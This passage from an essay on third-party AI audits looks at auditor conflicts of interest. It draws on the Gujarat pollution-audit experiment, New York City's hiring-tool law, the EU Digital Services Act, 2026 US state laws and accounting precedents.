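Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes another conflict, in which an evaluator reviews safety controls that her own firm helped to design. Farley and Lansang's otherwise careful proposal for mandatory audits, in *AI Auditing* (2025), could create the same conflict. In their hypothetical example, an auditor finds that an insurer's prices rely on outdated accident data, plans the remedy and introduces new controls into the company's systems. Later audits monitor compliance, and if she carries those out too,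 she will be assessing her own work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to get a yearly audit, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The regulator certified audit teams and rechecked their credentials every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

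Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They left about half the plants under the old rules. For the other half they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800.
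- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. The table compares the two groups at that point. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

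| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random auditor, central fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, the auditors reported that 7% of dust readings exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. This went well beyond the unintentional bias described above. The low fees suggest that some auditors never took the measurements.

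Some researchers have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The experiment gives some grounds for optimism. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them, so the result can't be due to better auditors joining the new scheme.

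About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together. In the paper, however, only the reduction in water pollution is statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

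The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator treated violations of different sizes. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a plant had reason to fear penalties from the regulator.

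The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They also argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor with a higher fee but no rechecks could pocket the money, and one who faced rechecks but depended on plants to hire her would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

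### How far Gujarat's result carries over to AI

Rechecking works best when a figure has one correct value. A second auditor given the invented lender's 2,000 decisions should calculate the same impact ratio as the first, so she would catch a false one. If an auditor falsified ten such figures and someone rechecked a random 20% of all figures, the chance that none of the ten would be rechecked is about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

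Many AI audits rely on fresh samples, which makes rechecking much weaker. If two honest auditors each tested 400 different people per group, at selection rates near 50%, the gaps they reported could differ by almost 10 percentage points by chance, so a recheck would expose only a large misreport. A recheck also can't settle which standard an auditor should have used. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit for each pollutant, but many AI auditors have to choose their own standards.

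Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and their visits were standardised and took about a day. Far fewer organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and learning how one company works may take months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields for this reason. A longer assignment gives the auditor more time to grow close to the company's staff, but the company still can't dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding.

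Gujarat's courts also had an unusual role in regulating pollution, and 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, stresses this history of judicial supervision. The state's old audits were so unreliable that the reform had a lot of room to improve them. If paid AI auditors are already more honest, the same reform would improve their reports less. The experiment is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its auditor can corrupt the auditor's report, but it is fairly weak evidence about how often this happens in AI.

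Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the plant nor the regulator can choose who audits whom. Plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed, so they cannot bargain over it.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

The main real-world test of mandatory bias audits is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants that they use the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer chooses the auditor, and the auditor's fee does not count as a disqualifying financial interest.

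The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the tool's output must be the main reason for the decision. In practice, the employer judges whether its own tool meets that test. A company whose recruiters glance at the software's rankings before calling the top ten candidates might conclude that the recruiters are making the decision and that the software needs no audit.

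For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found only 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers used "null compliance" to mean that nobody could tell from an employer's website why an audit or notice was missing.

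The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the American institute Data & Society interviewed fewer than 20 auditors and other experts about the law. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of audits that made hiring fairer. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed and had no clear standards for their role. One interviewee blamed heavy lobbying by large employment companies for narrowing the law's scope. During drafting, the city moved the duty to commission an audit from the tools' developers to the employers that use them, although an employer may have little of the data an auditor needs.

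An employer whose audit reveals a large disparity can keep using the tool. The law depends on publicity to discourage this, but applicants are unlikely to look up an impact ratio before applying for a job they need.

Still, the interviewees saw some benefits. The law gave auditors a standard test, and some companies adopted wider safeguards they might otherwise have skipped. One interviewee, who sold a "pre-audit" service, compared the law to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to be made before the better ones. A pre-audit can be useful if the company then repairs its tool before the official test, but less so if the company only learns which dates or job categories to leave out.

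The rules leave some room for that. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law allows an audit to exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, as long as the published results disclose the choice. It also lets the auditor decide how to access the system and what evidence to collect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits done under the law and listed data reliability and the choice of metrics among the law's problems. They work for an auditing company that sells software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in audits continuing, but a less obvious one in criticising them.

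### What the State Comptroller found

New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective", citing the handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one possible breach among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible breaches, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

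The Comptroller's audit resembles the rechecks in Gujarat, except that it checked the regulator's work instead of an auditor's. Employers weren't paying the department, so fees didn't cause its failure. The department had trouble spotting breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Complaints could hardly make up for this, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain about it.

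The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would probably produce more published audits, but it would not make them more impartial, because employers would still choose the auditors.

### The European Union's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act addresses some of these weaknesses. The European Commission decides which platforms are large enough to need a yearly audit, so a company can't exempt itself. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor also must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must commit not to do so for a year afterwards. No auditor can audit the same platform for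 more than ten consecutive years.

The audits cover all the platform's main duties under the Act, from handling complaints to assessing "systemic risks", which include discrimination. The auditor must rate the platform "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the rating is simply "positive", the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform must either make them or explain publicly why it has not.

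Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the first audits, which platforms published in late 2024. Several auditors reported that their clients had failed to meet particular obligations, which is some evidence that paid auditors don't always find what their clients want. The law also helps by requiring the auditor to give an opinion and the client to publish it.

Critics respond that the Act does not define important terms, such as a "reasonable" measure against a systemic risk. A platform can then supply the benchmark for its own audit. The auditor may correctly report that the platform followed its procedure for assessing discrimination, and readers may take this to mean that its feed does not discriminate. Before the Act passed, legal scholars had warned that audit firms competing for a few very rich clients might come to interpret the rules as those clients do.

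### The American measures of 2026

Three US states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and the White House obtained a voluntary agreement. The table's information on the state laws comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised legislators in Illinois and testified on the California bills.

| Measure | What it does | What the audits are about |
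| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers, with rules on access and publication | Developers' plans for catastrophic risks |
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene groups to write standards for auditors | Safety and legal compliance |
| California AB 1405 | Sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling or doing AI audits | AI audits in general |
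| Virginia HB 797 | Has a state commission study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law | Not yet settled |
| White House accord | Commits six companies to hire an outside auditor or evaluator | Internal controls on frontier models |

Of these state laws, the Coalition describes only Illinois's as requiring a company to have an audit. That law is aimed at disasters, which would not normally include an unfair hiring tool. California's register could matter more for bias because it seems to apply to anyone who audits AI, including someone who checks a lender's impact ratio.

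President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a "super intelligence" safety accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an independent outsider assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems. The named risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but not bias.

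The accord creates no legal duty, though its text allows that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

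Desai objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules on qualifications, but anyone can check her point against the accord's wording. The board committee helps a little, because an auditor has less to fear when she reports to independent directors instead of the managers whose work she is criticising. This holds only if those managers don't also decide whether to rehire her.

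### The comparison with accounting

Defenders of paid audits point out that companies have long hired the firms that check their accounts, and investors still rely on the results. The Transparency Coalition argues that an accounting firm stakes its reputation on every audit it signs. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light.

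Andersen's fate shows that an auditor can be punished by the loss of its reputation, but that risk did not protect its clients' investors. The punishment is also unreliable. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020, and it is still one of the world's four largest accounting firms. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even a market with a few prominent firms needs a regulator to keep reports reliable.

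Credit ratings provide a closer test of the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because the companies were not assigned to agencies at random, but it is consistent with that experiment's findings.

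Accounting also has supports that AI auditing mostly lacks. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB and gave it the power to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The Act also limits the other services auditors can sell to a client they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Accountants also share detailed standards, and cash in a bank account is easier to verify than fairness. Farley and Lansang want AI audits to have the same foundations of professional auditors, agreed standards and government oversight. Without them, the success of paid audits in accounting is weak evidence that paid audits of AI will succeed.

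### Registers, random assignment and public money

A register like California's lets a state exclude unqualified auditors and, if the law allows, remove dishonest ones. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they misreported 29% of readings. Certification did little because the regulator rarely checked their work and plants could still choose their own auditors. A register would do more if the state used it to assign auditors, or at least to record how often they give clients a failing result and how closely their figures match a recheck.

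Randomly assigning auditors is the approach with the best evidence. It suits routine bias audits, where many firms can do the same calculation to a published standard. If 100 lenders each paid $48,000 into a fund, the fund would cover 100 audits at $40,000 each and 20 full rechecks at the same price. The rechecks would add a fifth to the bill, and no lender could reward an auditor for a pass. Gujarat's reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, by the researchers' tentative estimate, brought benefits of $7,300, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

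Public funding means auditors don't rely on the audited company for money, which matters most when only a few organisations can do the work and each depends on a handful of clients. But it exposes auditors to budget cuts and political pressure, and a government with its own view of what a neutral chatbot would say also has a stake in the result. A levy on companies would reduce pressure from both industry and government if the law fixed the rate and a body independent of both assigned the auditors.

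For now, a reader of a paid audit can ask who chose the auditor, who set the scope, whether the company could have withheld the report, and how often the auditor has failed a client. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessments to involve fewer conflicts of interest than purely internal ones, which is probably true even when the company pays. But if an auditor has never failed a client, the clients may all have deserved to pass, or they may have chosen that auditor because they expected it to pass them.
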